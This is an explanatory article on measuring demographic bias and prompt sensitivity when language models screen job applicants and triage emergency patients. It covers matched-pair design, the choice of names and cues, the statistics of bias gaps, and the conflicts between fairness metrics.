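# Prompt sensitivity and demographic bias in language-model decisions for hiring and clinical triage

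## What language models decide in hiring and triage, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that continues a piece of writing. Employers use these models to screen job applications, and researchers are testing them on triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. In both settings, the model's answer can change with details that should make no difference. Demographic bias is a change in the answer based on who the person appears to be, such as when a first name suggests race, a title indicates sex, or insurance status suggests income. Prompt sensitivity is a change based on how the question is asked, including its wording, order and format. The two are hard to study separately because an auditor may find a gap between groups under one wording and none under another.

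### From prompt to decision

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. It usually opens with a system message, in which the deployer (the company or hospital running the system) sets the model's role and standing instructions, followed by the case to be judged. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a short hiring prompt. Their system message gives the model the role of an HR manager and limits its answer to a single lowercase word, "yes" to advance the candidate to a phone screen or "no" to reject them. The second message gives the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, then the candidate's profile in JSON, a format that labels each item of data. Software finds the first "yes" or "no" in the reply and records it as the decision.

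The model produces that word by calculation. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token *i* in its vocabulary it computes a score *z*ᵢ. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the sampling temperature, which the deployer can usually set. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the model gives an application a 55% probability of "yes" and a 45% probability of "no". It samples its answer from those probabilities, so the same applicant would get a "no" in about 45 out of 100 runs. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which raises the probability of "yes" to about 60%. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the more likely word, here "yes", approaches 100%.

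Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes random sampling but makes bias harder to measure. If changing the name lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the decision reverses, but a larger drop from 95% to 70% doesn't change the output. Identical requests can also return different outputs, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. On commercial services this can happen even at temperature zero, because the arithmetic varies slightly with how the provider batches requests.

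A language model predicts each token from the text before it, including the tokens it has already written. A summary or line of reasoning written before a score can therefore change the score. Some deployers ask the model to reason before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

### Decisions about applicants

Employers can use a model at several points in hiring. In retrieval, software searches a database for candidates who resemble a job posting, often by converting each document into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A model may then score each applicant separately or rank them against one another, in which case moving one applicant up moves another down. It may also summarise the file for a recruiter, who reads the summary first and may read nothing else, or decide who advances to an interview. Errors in the early stages are the hardest to notice because recruiters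 never see the applicants the search missed.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, built a multi-step hiring pipeline. They took 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district and gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview. The model summarised the candidate's qualifications, then gave scores from 1 to 5 for experience, professionalism, fit and an overall hiring recommendation. To turn scores into decisions, the researchers also had to choose a cut-off. With GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants at a cut-off of 5, less often at 4, and at nearly the same rate at 3. The estimates at the higher cut-offs are imprecise, but the employer's choice of cut-off is clearly part of the system being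 tested.

How much bias an audit finds also depends on which output it examines. Keita and colleagues gave models versions of the same résumé with different identity cues (any text that signals a group) and had them estimate a salary, list ten suitable jobs and write a short rationale. GPT-4o-mini, in the role of a recruiter, gave salary estimates that were $899 higher on average for the version with male cues. Across the models they tested, the job lists tilted only slightly towards managerial titles for men.

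Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary with who is surveyed. SHRM (2026), the US association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals; 27% reported AI in recruiting, and 62% worked in organisations that used AI somewhere. SHRM lists résumé screening and candidate matching among the common uses. In a poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). That figure includes scheduling interviews, and only 35% named screening or ranking applications. Both surveys asked about AI in general, so the share using language models to judge applicants could be smaller. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms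 discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

### Decisions about patients

The central decision in triage is how urgently a patient needs care. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). A nurse assigns the level by working through four questions in order.

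1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need before staff can admit, discharge or transfer them? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
4. Are the vital signs outside safe limits? For an adult these include a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute and oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

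Each type of resource counts once, so two different blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Stitching a cut counts as one, but tablets, crutches and prescription refills don't count.

For example, five adults might arrive in the same hour. One who is unresponsive and has stopped breathing is level 1. Another, who is stable but has chest pain that suggests a heart attack, is level 2. A man with moderate abdominal pain and normal vital signs is level 3 because he will need blood tests and a CT scan. A woman with a cut that needs stitches is level 4, and a man who has only run out of his blood-pressure tablets is level 5. If the man with abdominal pain had arrived with a pulse of 118, the nurse would have considered moving him to level 2 at the fourth question.

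Much of this is judgement, particularly at the second question. A patient who rates pain at 7 out of 10 or higher may be assigned level 2, but the handbook does not require it. The nurse has to judge what is causing the pain. Someone who reports a 10 from an uncomplicated bone or joint injury can wait after ice and pain relief, whereas severe pain from a sickle cell crisis calls for level 2. In studies cited in the handbook, accuracy was 59% for the scale as a whole and about 43% at the second question.

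Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini. The system message gives the model the role of a triage nurse with over 20 years of experience, paraphrases the five levels, and requires a reply in a JSON-like format with a level and a brief justification. Each case then states the patient's sex, race, age, main complaint, vital signs and pain score. The paraphrase lists stroke under level 1, but the handbook puts signs of stroke at level 2 unless the patient needs immediate lifesaving treatment. A model that followed this prompt exactly would therefore disagree with a well-trained nurse on some stroke cases for reasons unrelated to the patient's identity.

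A deployer can also ask a model which tests to order or where to send the patient. Both decisions are related to the urgency level, because levels 3 to 5 depend on the tests a nurse expects the patient to need, and some departments use the level to direct patients to treatment areas outside the main department. A model that predicted fewer tests for one group would tend to rank that group as less urgent.

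There is less evidence of actual use in triage than in hiring. Zhang used stored records from a Boston hospital, so the study doesn't show how often hospitals let a language model make the decision. Computer-aided triage is older than the use of language models for it. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) describes an electronic system that was more sensitive than ESI version 4 in identifying patients who needed admission. It also describes other prediction models that performed well in prospective evaluation but that nobody had yet studied in real-time use.

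### How people decide

A model's bias is hard to interpret without comparing it to that of the recruiters and nurses who make these decisions now. For hiring, the comparison comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers submit applications that differ only in signals of identity and count the replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names distinctive of White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names distinctive of Black Americans, a gap that Gao and colleagues put at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%.

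Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the exercise with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Keita and colleagues cite the study's finding that the contact rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues cite 1.6 points, which is the gap after adjustment for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 field studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time.

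Most of the evidence on triage comes from hospital records, which never contain two identical patients, so Sax and colleagues judged each ESI level against the care the patient went on to receive. A patient placed at level 3 who then needed a lifesaving intervention, for example, counted as undertriaged, meaning ranked as less urgent than the condition warranted. Across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, nurses assigned the wrong level in 32.2%. Most of these errors ranked the patient as too urgent, and undertriage occurred in 3.3% of visits. After adjustment for age, vital signs, existing illness and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients, and Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women. Black patients were also slightly more likely than White patients to be ranked too urgent.

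*Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022) compared patients with the same main symptom at one hospital. For abdominal pain, the mean triage level was 2.71 for White patients, 2.82 for Black patients and 2.80 for Hispanic patients, where a higher number means less urgent. This is weaker evidence of bias than the Californian study because the comparison did not adjust for age. White patients in the hospital study had a median age of 58, compared with 52 for Black patients, and age can properly move a patient with abdominal pain from level 3 to level 2.

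The evidence on sex bias is mixed. Women in the Californian data had a 19% lower risk of undertriage than men, but women with chest pain in Western Australia were less likely than men to get the most urgent score. *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* matched 29,637 of these women with 29,637 statistically similar men, and staff gave that score to 0.9% of the women and 2.1% of the men. Among the matched patients who had one of the study's tracked outcomes within 30 days, however, the scores of men and women did not differ significantly. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* covered more than 30,000 visits to a Jerusalem hospital and found no clinically meaningful difference in how long men and women waited to be triaged, though patients who are triaged promptly can still be assigned the wrong level.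 A model should therefore be compared with human triage of the same complaint in the same setting, because there is no single "human sex bias" to use as a baseline.

### Unequal treatment, unequal outcomes and instability

People who call a model biased may have any of three findings in mind, and the remedies differ.

Unequal treatment means making different decisions about people with identical qualifications or symptoms. Auditors test for it with matched pairs, two versions of one résumé or patient case that differ only in the person's identity. When Gaebler and colleagues changed names, pronouns and titles in the teaching applications, eight models of the time gave moderately higher marks to women than to men, and most gave somewhat higher marks to minority applicants than to White ones. In medicine, a different decision can be correct. A pregnant patient with systolic blood pressure above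 150 is assigned to level 2 even without other symptoms, but no such rule applies to a man with the same reading.

Unequal outcomes are differences in how real groups fare, such as a gap between the shares of men and women who reach an interview. They may come from the model or from differences among the applicants, and US employment law addresses them separately from unequal treatment. When Gaebler and colleagues blinded the real applications by removing names, pronouns and other obvious identity cues, the differences in selection rates hardly changed. The models could still infer race and sex from what remained.

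A proxy, a detail correlated with a group without naming it, can have the same effect in triage. Zhang found that GPT-4o-mini rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance. Zhang also found that White patients in the hospital's records came by ambulance more often than equally ill Black patients, so applying the same rule to everyone would favour White patients.

Similar overall rates can also hide disparities. Hoffmann, Foster, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department for Behavioral Health*, found undertriage in 8.1% of visits by Hispanic children, 8.3% by Black children and 8.5% by White children. ALiEM, an emergency-medicine education site, reports that after adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White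 children.

Instability is a change in a model's decision that is unrelated to the person's identity. For example, a model may answer "yes" to a file on one run and "no" to the same file on the next, or change its answer when the prompt says "educator" instead of "teacher". Instability can be unfair to the individual without disadvantaging any group.

A model can have any one of these faults without the others. Suppose three models each screen the same 100 men and 100 women applying to supervise a warehouse. Sixty of the men and 30 of the women hold a forklift certificate, and another 30 women have a college diploma but no certificate.

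| Model's rule | Men advanced | Women advanced | Same file under a name of the other sex | Same file run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance everyone with a certificate | 60 | 30 | Same decision | Same decision |
| Advance everyone with a certificate, and women with a diploma | 60 | 60 | Decision changes for anyone with only a diploma | Same decision |
| Advance half at random | About 50 | About 50 | No consistent effect | Decision changes half the time |

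The certificate rule applies the same test to men and women but produces unequal outcomes. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the job requires driving a forklift. The diploma rule treats men and women unequally but selects them at equal rates, so an audit of selection rates alone would miss the problem. The random rule is the easiest to misread because it gives Emily and Ryan different answers in about half of all matched pairs. An auditor who ran each pair only once and picked out the cases where Emily lost could mistake random variation for discrimination.

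## Making résumés and patient cases that differ only in identity

A matched pair is evidence of unequal treatment only if its two versions differ in nothing but the person's identity. Changing Ryan to Emily on a résumé can also change how old or well-off the applicant seems, and changing "he" to "she" in a patient's notes can leave a female patient with a prostate condition. To avoid these problems, an auditor has to choose source cases and identity cues, write and check both versions, and drop any case that can't be made plausible in both.

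### Choosing the source cases

Real records are as detailed and messy as the ones a deployed model will process, but they also contain clues to the original person's identity. Before Gaebler and colleagues could assign new identities to their Texas teaching applications, they had to remove names, titles, pronouns and colleges, along with any mention of a husband, a wife or being a parent. They also removed the locations of jobs held during college, which might have contradicted the newly assigned college.

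Hospital notes can also reflect information that wasn't available at triage, depending on when they were written. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reproduce the triage levels that nurses had recorded, then swapped the patients' sex. Their main source was 144,888 visits to Bordeaux University Hospital, with notes written at triage. For a second test, they used records from a Boston hospital, where the free text came from discharge notes. They removed sections irrelevant at triage, but a doctor who already knows the diagnosis may describe the first symptoms differently from a triage nurse.

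Keita and colleagues took a middle course, adding identities to 2,484 public résumés that had already been anonymised. Nearly every employer appears only as "Company Name", which prevents a famous employer from influencing the model but also gives the model less information for estimating a salary. The models may have seen these résumés in training, but this matters less because all versions of a résumé share the same source text. Fully invented cases avoid the privacy and redaction problems, but they make the auditor's idea of a typical applicant or patient part of the test.

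### Names, stated race and what else they signal

Few applicants state their race on a résumé, so hiring audits usually use names to signal it. A triage record normally gives the patient's sex and age, and Zhang's prompt also stated race. Stating race makes the intended group clear, but it may also reveal the purpose of the test. A model that shows no bias when a person is described as "Black" could still show bias against a distinctively Black name.

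However, names can also suggest class and nationality. For *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed 600 full names to 4,026 people in the United States and asked them to guess each person's race, income, education and citizenship. Respondents associated the Black and Hispanic names with less education and lower incomes than the White names, and were about 20 percentage points less likely to think that people with Hispanic names were US citizens. If a model treats two names differently, it could therefore be responding to class or nationality. An auditor can use these ratings to choose names that people associate with similar incomes and education, though those names may be less typical of the group. Crabtree and colleagues also point out that class may be part of how racial discrimination works, so controlling for it could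 remove some of what the auditor wants to measure. They add that stating race outright may evoke even more associations than a name does.

First names also go in and out of fashion, so Nancy suggests an older woman than Madison does. Keita and colleagues limited this problem by giving each résumé an age band, such as 45–54, and keeping it the same in every version.

Language models also split names into tokens, which adds a complication that doesn't arise with human recruiters. Common names tend to be a single token, and rarer ones are split into several. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that White names and male names were more often single tokens. They put 686 first names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should not affect the answer, and recorded which wrong answers the model chose for each name. They then tried to sort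 the names into groups using only these errors. For a fair model, the sorting would be right about half the time. For BERT, an early language model, it was right nearly every time in most comparisons, including those between names of the same race and sex with different numbers of tokens. Race still mattered when the number of tokens was equal, since the errors perfectly separated single-token names of Black women from those of White women.

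The results were weaker for two other early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and the questions had nothing to do with hiring. The precaution still takes little effort. An auditor can run the candidate names through the tested model's tokenizer and balance the token counts between groups. A list balanced for one model may not be balanced for another, since "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2. Balancing also only helps explain a gap. If a model marks applicants down because their names break into several tokens, and those applicants are mostly Black, the model still puts Black applicants at a disadvantage.

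### One name or a thousand

When a study uses only a few names, it is hard to tell whether a difference in treatment is due to the group or to the particular names. *Do black lives matter to employers?*, a field experiment with human employers, used one name for each combination of race, sex and previous job. The Black male former police officer was always Jabari Washington, and the White one was always Ethan Becker. If employers preferred Becker, the reason could be race or something peculiar to either name, and sending more applications under the same two names would not show which.

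Gaebler and colleagues used 20 full names for each combination of race and sex. They took the names from North Carolina's voter file, using a statistical model to find those that most strongly predicted each group. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per combination, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés.

Large pools also have a drawback, because they include names that signal the group only weakly. More than a third of Keita and colleagues' Black versions had a surname, such as Johnson, that was also in their White pool. When they showed four models only the title and name, the models identified the group correctly for 94% of the Arab names but 46% of the Black names. A name that a model doesn't associate with the intended group can't show how the model treats that group, so an audit with many weak names may report a smaller gap than one with a few strong names.

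### Writing, checking and excluding

After choosing the identity cues, the auditor has to make every other detail consistent with them. A historically Black college would signal an applicant's race whatever the name, so Gaebler and colleagues randomly assigned each applicant one of three large, diverse Texas universities.

Patient notes need more editing than résumés because they refer to the patient's sex throughout. Guerra-Adames and colleagues gave a language model seven worked examples and had it rewrite each note to swap the patient's sex. Because the notes were in French, the model had to change articles, adjectives and participles as well as pronouns. An emergency physician and a doctoral researcher then reviewed 750 of the swaps. They agreed on 742, and neither marked any as failed, the category for notes with invented or changed clinical facts.

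Some cases have no plausible counterpart of the other sex. The same researchers excluded complaints about the menstrual cycle or the genital organs, and searched the remaining notes for word stems such as "uter-" and "prostat-". Obstetric cases must be excluded for the same reason, so a sex-swap audit can't measure how well a model triages pregnant patients. Keyword searches also miss swaps that read plausibly but change the possible diagnoses. Sudden lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman could be an ectopic pregnancy, but swapping the patient's sex removes that possibility even if the note contains no sex-specific words.

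Résumés can become implausible in the same way. Keita and colleagues ended the Black version of every résumé, even those for teachers, with a line about the National Society of Black Engineers and mentoring in science and technology. They added a language to the Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions. An employer could reasonably value either addition, so the differences between racial groups in this study can't be attributed to race alone.

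One useful check is to compare the texts of the different versions. Keita and colleagues' software rejected versions that differed anywhere outside the inserted cues, which protects against accidental edits but not against a badly chosen cue. Their template put "A" before an adjective at the start of each summary, which produced errors such as "A understanding". Four of the ten male adjectives begin with a vowel, compared with two of the ten female ones, so this error could be more common in summaries with male adjectives.

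The other check is to ask the model to identify the person's race or sex. In most cases, the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested gave the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time. With Keita and colleagues' full résumés, models identified the intended group in at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but in only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones. For the White versions, they usually answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing Black and White versions in this study is therefore closer to comparing Black applicants with applicants of no stated race.

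### Twelve versions of one résumé

The study by Keita and colleagues shows how much a test can depend on its cues. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for each sex in six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White), for a total of 29,808. Work history, education and listed skills stayed the same, but the male and female versions differed in two sets of cues. The identity header gave the name, title and pronouns, such as "Mrs. Nancy Wright (she/her)" or "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)". The descriptors were an opening adjective, a leadership phrase and a sentence of praise from colleagues. The researchers matched the descriptors to gender stereotypes, describing women as "caring" and "supportive", for example, and men as "strategic" and "driven".

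Every version went to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and small models from Meta (Llama) and Mistral. All are well behind the current generation. Each model responded under two assigned personas. The regular recruiter persona had 4 to 10 years of experience, relied on intuition under time pressure and had no training in reducing bias. The senior HR expert had 10 to 25 years of experience, used standardised frameworks and had received fairness training.

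When told to base the salary on the entire profile, the models gave the male versions a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and persona. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The male average was also higher in each of the six groups, but these results are not independent because every group received the same descriptors. Changing the instruction to "based on the name only", while still supplying the whole résumé, widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations. For Mistral as the regular recruiter, it grew from $2,088 to $4,846. That wording may lead the model to rely more on the name, so it is better treated as a stress test than as normal use.

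The models' written recommendations used more words of warmth for women and more words of assertiveness for men, but much of this was repetition of adjectives the researchers had included in the cues. With those adjectives removed from both versions, the warmth difference under the regular recruiter fell from 1.0–2.3 percentage points to 0–1.3. The models' lists of suitable jobs for men and women shared few titles, but in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two lists from the same prompt shared about as few.

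### Taking the bundle apart

The main study changed the header and the descriptors together, so a model could produce the salary gap by favouring men, by favouring "driven" people, or both. To separate these explanations, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés in White and Black versions. Besides the original male and female versions, they wrote one with a male header and female-coded descriptors and one with a female header and male-coded descriptors.

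Let *S* be the estimated salary, with the header first (M or F) and the descriptors second (m or f). The effect of the header is its average effect under the two sets of descriptors:

header effect = ½[(*S*Mf − *S*Ff) + (*S*Mm − *S*Fm)]

The descriptor effect is the same calculation with the roles reversed:

descriptor effect = ½[(*S*Fm − *S*Ff) + (*S*Mm − *S*Mf)]

The header and descriptor effects add up to *S*Mm − *S*Ff, the original gap. For DeepSeek as the regular recruiter, the male header added $797 with female-coded descriptors and $1,619 with male-coded ones, an average of $1,208. The male-coded descriptors added an average of $842. The header therefore accounted for 59% of the $2,050 gap.

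The table gives both effects as a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model | Regular recruiter: header | Regular recruiter: descriptors | Senior expert: header | Senior expert: descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | +1.03 | −0.19* | +1.49 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +0.45* | +1.51 |
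| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +1.99 | +1.68 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +0.47* | +2.85 |

Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. It had no detectable effect for GPT-4o-mini, so the $899 premium for male versions in the main study probably came from the descriptors. That figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of a woman's name, and hiding names from the model would probably not have closed the gap.

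It is less clear whether the descriptor effect is itself a bias. Paying "decisive" people more than "empathetic" ones would disadvantage women if referees describe women as empathetic. But the male leadership phrases included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", while the female ones included "team lead" and "people manager", and paying a senior manager more is not discrimination. When both versions used "business leader", the only phrase on both lists, the gap stayed positive in all ten combinations but was statistically clear in only six. It would have been better to use phrases of equal rank.

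The fairness-trained persona did not reliably narrow the gap. Across five models and three salary instructions, it significantly narrowed the gap in seven of fifteen comparisons and widened it in two, both with Llama. With the entire-profile instruction, the only significant change in the gap was a $321 reduction for GPT-3.5. The persona had a larger effect on overall salary estimates, raising Llama's by 7.2% and lowering Mistral's by 9.4%. The two roles differ in experience, method and training, and some runs used different settings, so these results don't show whether mentioning fairness training helps. Testing that would require changing only the sentence that mentions it.

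Parts of the header can also be varied separately. With GPT-3.5 as the regular recruiter, changing "Ms." to "Mrs." widened the gap by $570, which suggests that marital status played a part. Testing every combination of name, title, pronouns and descriptors would take 2⁴ = 16 versions of each résumé, and many would be contradictory, such as one with both "Mr." and "she/her".

Guerra-Adames and colleagues' results show why partial swaps need care. When they changed only the references to sex in the text, the model moved more patients to a more urgent level than to a less urgent one, by 10.3 percentage points for men rewritten as women and 12.3 points for women rewritten as men. Changing only the sex field had the reverse effect, by 3.8 points for both swaps. A shift in the same direction whichever sex the patient starts with can't be a preference for men or women. The partial edit is a likelier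 cause than the researchers' explanation, which is that the text and the field have opposite effects. When they changed both together, the shifts were about one point and ran in opposite directions for the two swaps, as an effect of sex should. A safer way to test the parts of a header separately is to start with a version that has no identity cues and add the name, then the title, then the pronouns, so that no version contradicts itself.

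### What a written case leaves out

A recruiter who screens résumés works from roughly the same information as the model, but a triage nurse can see the patient. Guerra-Adames and colleagues list tone of voice, visible distress, agitation and general demeanour among the things their records lack. A note may also give a rate of 24 breaths a minute without recording that the patient is leaning forward and can't finish a sentence. Pallor, sweating and an unsteady walk may go unrecorded too.

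These omissions matter little for testing a model that will receive only the written record, but they matter a great deal for comparing it with nurses, who could assign a different triage level for reasons not in the record. The record also partly reflects the nurse's judgement. If a nurse writes "anxious" for a woman and "in distress" for a man with the same symptoms, swapping the patient's sex changes the pronouns but not the description, so both versions of the case contain the nurse's original judgement.

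## Calculating a bias gap and separating it from random variation

### From pairs to a gap

When a model has answered yes or no to both versions of a résumé, it has either given the same answer twice or favoured one version. Only the pairs with different answers, which statisticians call discordant pairs, contribute to the gap between the groups. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the White-named version gets a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named version does. Pairs with two yeses raise both groups' selection rates equally, so they cancel out:

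selection-rate gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 such pairs through GPT-3.5. In 953 pairs only the White-named version got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named one did. Three measures follow from these counts:

- The selection-rate gap is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.
- The flip rate, the share of pairs whose two versions receive different decisions, is 1,396 / 24,024, or 5.8%.
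- The directional ratio, the number of flips against one group divided by the number against the other, is 953 / 443, or 2.15.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the 1,396 pairs would split into about 698 each way. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

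χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time and would almost never produce 186. With few discordant pairs, the auditor should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Four pairs that all go the same way give a probability of 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%, which isn't significant at the 5% level, but six give 3.1%, which is.

### What each measure can miss

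Audits of real groups use additional measures because they compare different people rather than two versions of one person. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study of sex bias in triage, defines the last three measures in this table. Their formulas use absolute values.

| Measure | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | *r*A − *r*B | Opposite biases in different jobs, which cancel out |
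| Impact ratio | *r*B / *r*A, where A is the most-selected group | Gaps of many points when both rates are high |
| Flip rate | (*b* + *c*) / *n* | Which group loses, and whether the flips are random |
| Directional ratio | *b* / *c* | How often decisions flip at all |
| Demographic parity difference | *u*F − *u*M | Changes that don't cross the line between levels 2 and 3 |
| Equalised odds gap | The larger of *t*F − *t*M and *f*F − *f*M | Bias in the reference judgements |
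| Calibration gap | The largest value of *a*F − *a*M at any triage level | Unequal treatment of identical patients |

Here *r* is a group's selection rate, and F and M stand for female and male patients. The share of patients whom the model rates urgent (level 1 or 2) is *u*, so the demographic parity difference is a selection-rate gap with "urgent" as the decision. Among patients the nurse rated urgent, the share whom the model also rates urgent is the true positive rate, *t*. Among those the nurse rated non-urgent, the share whom the model rates urgent is the false positive rate, *f*. The share of patients at a given level who are later admitted to hospital is *a*.

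Under the well-known four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines issued in 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. If an employer advances 50% of one group and 48% of another, the ratio is 0.96 and the employer passes. If it advances 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.70 and it fails, although the gap is only one point larger. This is reasonable because applicants in the disadvantaged group lose almost a third of an already small chance. But the rule is lenient when most people pass. GPT-3.5 accepted about 91% of Gao and colleagues' applications, so its 2.12-point gap corresponds to a ratio of about 0.98.

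The ratio is also unreliable in small samples. If an employer selects two of 20 applicants from one group and one of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.5, and selecting one more applicant from the second group would raise it to 1. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, an account of Gaebler and colleagues' study, describes the impact ratios for the real teaching applicants as too imprecise for strong conclusions. The researchers therefore turned to matched pairs.

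Pooling jobs can hide a disparity even in a very large sample. HRD's article *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* describes a study of 4 million applications in which a tool could pass an audit on its overall figures while screening out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job as well as for the whole employer.

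### Why the measures disagree

Some of these measures can't be satisfied at the same time. Suppose a model labels 100 older and 100 younger patients as urgent or non-urgent, and the hospital later admits those who turn out to need it.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 50 | 20 |
| Admitted, of those rated urgent | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Admitted, of those rated non-urgent | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
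| Rated urgent, of all those admitted | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Rated urgent, of those not admitted | 10 of 55 (18%) | 4 of 76 (5%) |

The calibration gap is zero because patients rated "urgent" have an 80% chance of admission at any age, so a doctor can read the rating the same way for every patient. But a younger patient who needs admission is much less likely than an older one to be rated urgent. The equalised odds gap, with admission as the reference, is 22 points, and the demographic parity difference is 30 points.

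Tuning the model can't remove this conflict. Young and Matthews cite a 2017 proof by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova that, when two groups differ in how often they have the outcome, a model can't equalise all of these properties except in special cases. The reason is a relationship that holds within any group:

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *t*

Here *p* is the share of the group that needs admission and *v* is the share of the group's urgent ratings that are correct. In the example, *v* is 80% for both groups, but *p* is 45% for older patients and 24% for younger ones. If the true positive rate were also the same for both groups, the formula implies that their false positive rates would differ. All three measures can match across the groups only if the groups have equal need or the model's urgent ratings are never wrong. An auditor therefore has to decide which error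 matters most. In triage, the strongest case is for prioritising the true positive rate, since failing to recognise a very sick patient usually does more harm than seeing a healthier one too soon.

Matched pairs can show a bias that all of the group measures miss. Young and Matthews found a calibration gap of only 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and a demographic parity difference of 2.4 points, both within the limits they had set in advance. But when swapping the patient's sex changed the triage level, the female version got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version. Calibration compares women and men whom the model has already placed at the same level, so it can't show that some of those women would have been placed at a more urgent level if they were men.

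### Repeat runs

An auditor cannot interpret a flip rate without knowing how often the model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. The repeat-run flip rate measures this by sending identical prompts twice. If the model answers yes with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 50%, when *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how bias adds to this variation. If the two versions have probabilities *p*A and *p*B of a yes, then:

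expected flip rate = average repeat-run flip rate + (*p*A − *p*B)²

Suppose changing a name lowers the chance of a yes from 55% to 45%. Repeat runs of either version disagree 49.5% of the time, and the two versions disagree with each other 50.5% of the time. The 10-point bias adds only one point to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the repeat-run rate is not evidence of fairness. The selection-rate gap is a better measure of bias because it shows the full 10 points.

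Bellibatlu and colleagues also measured repeat-run variation. They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a clinical agent, a model that makes a series of decisions about each patient. Decisions by their main model, which its service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed between runs in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted it. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rate measured for one model or decision applies to another.

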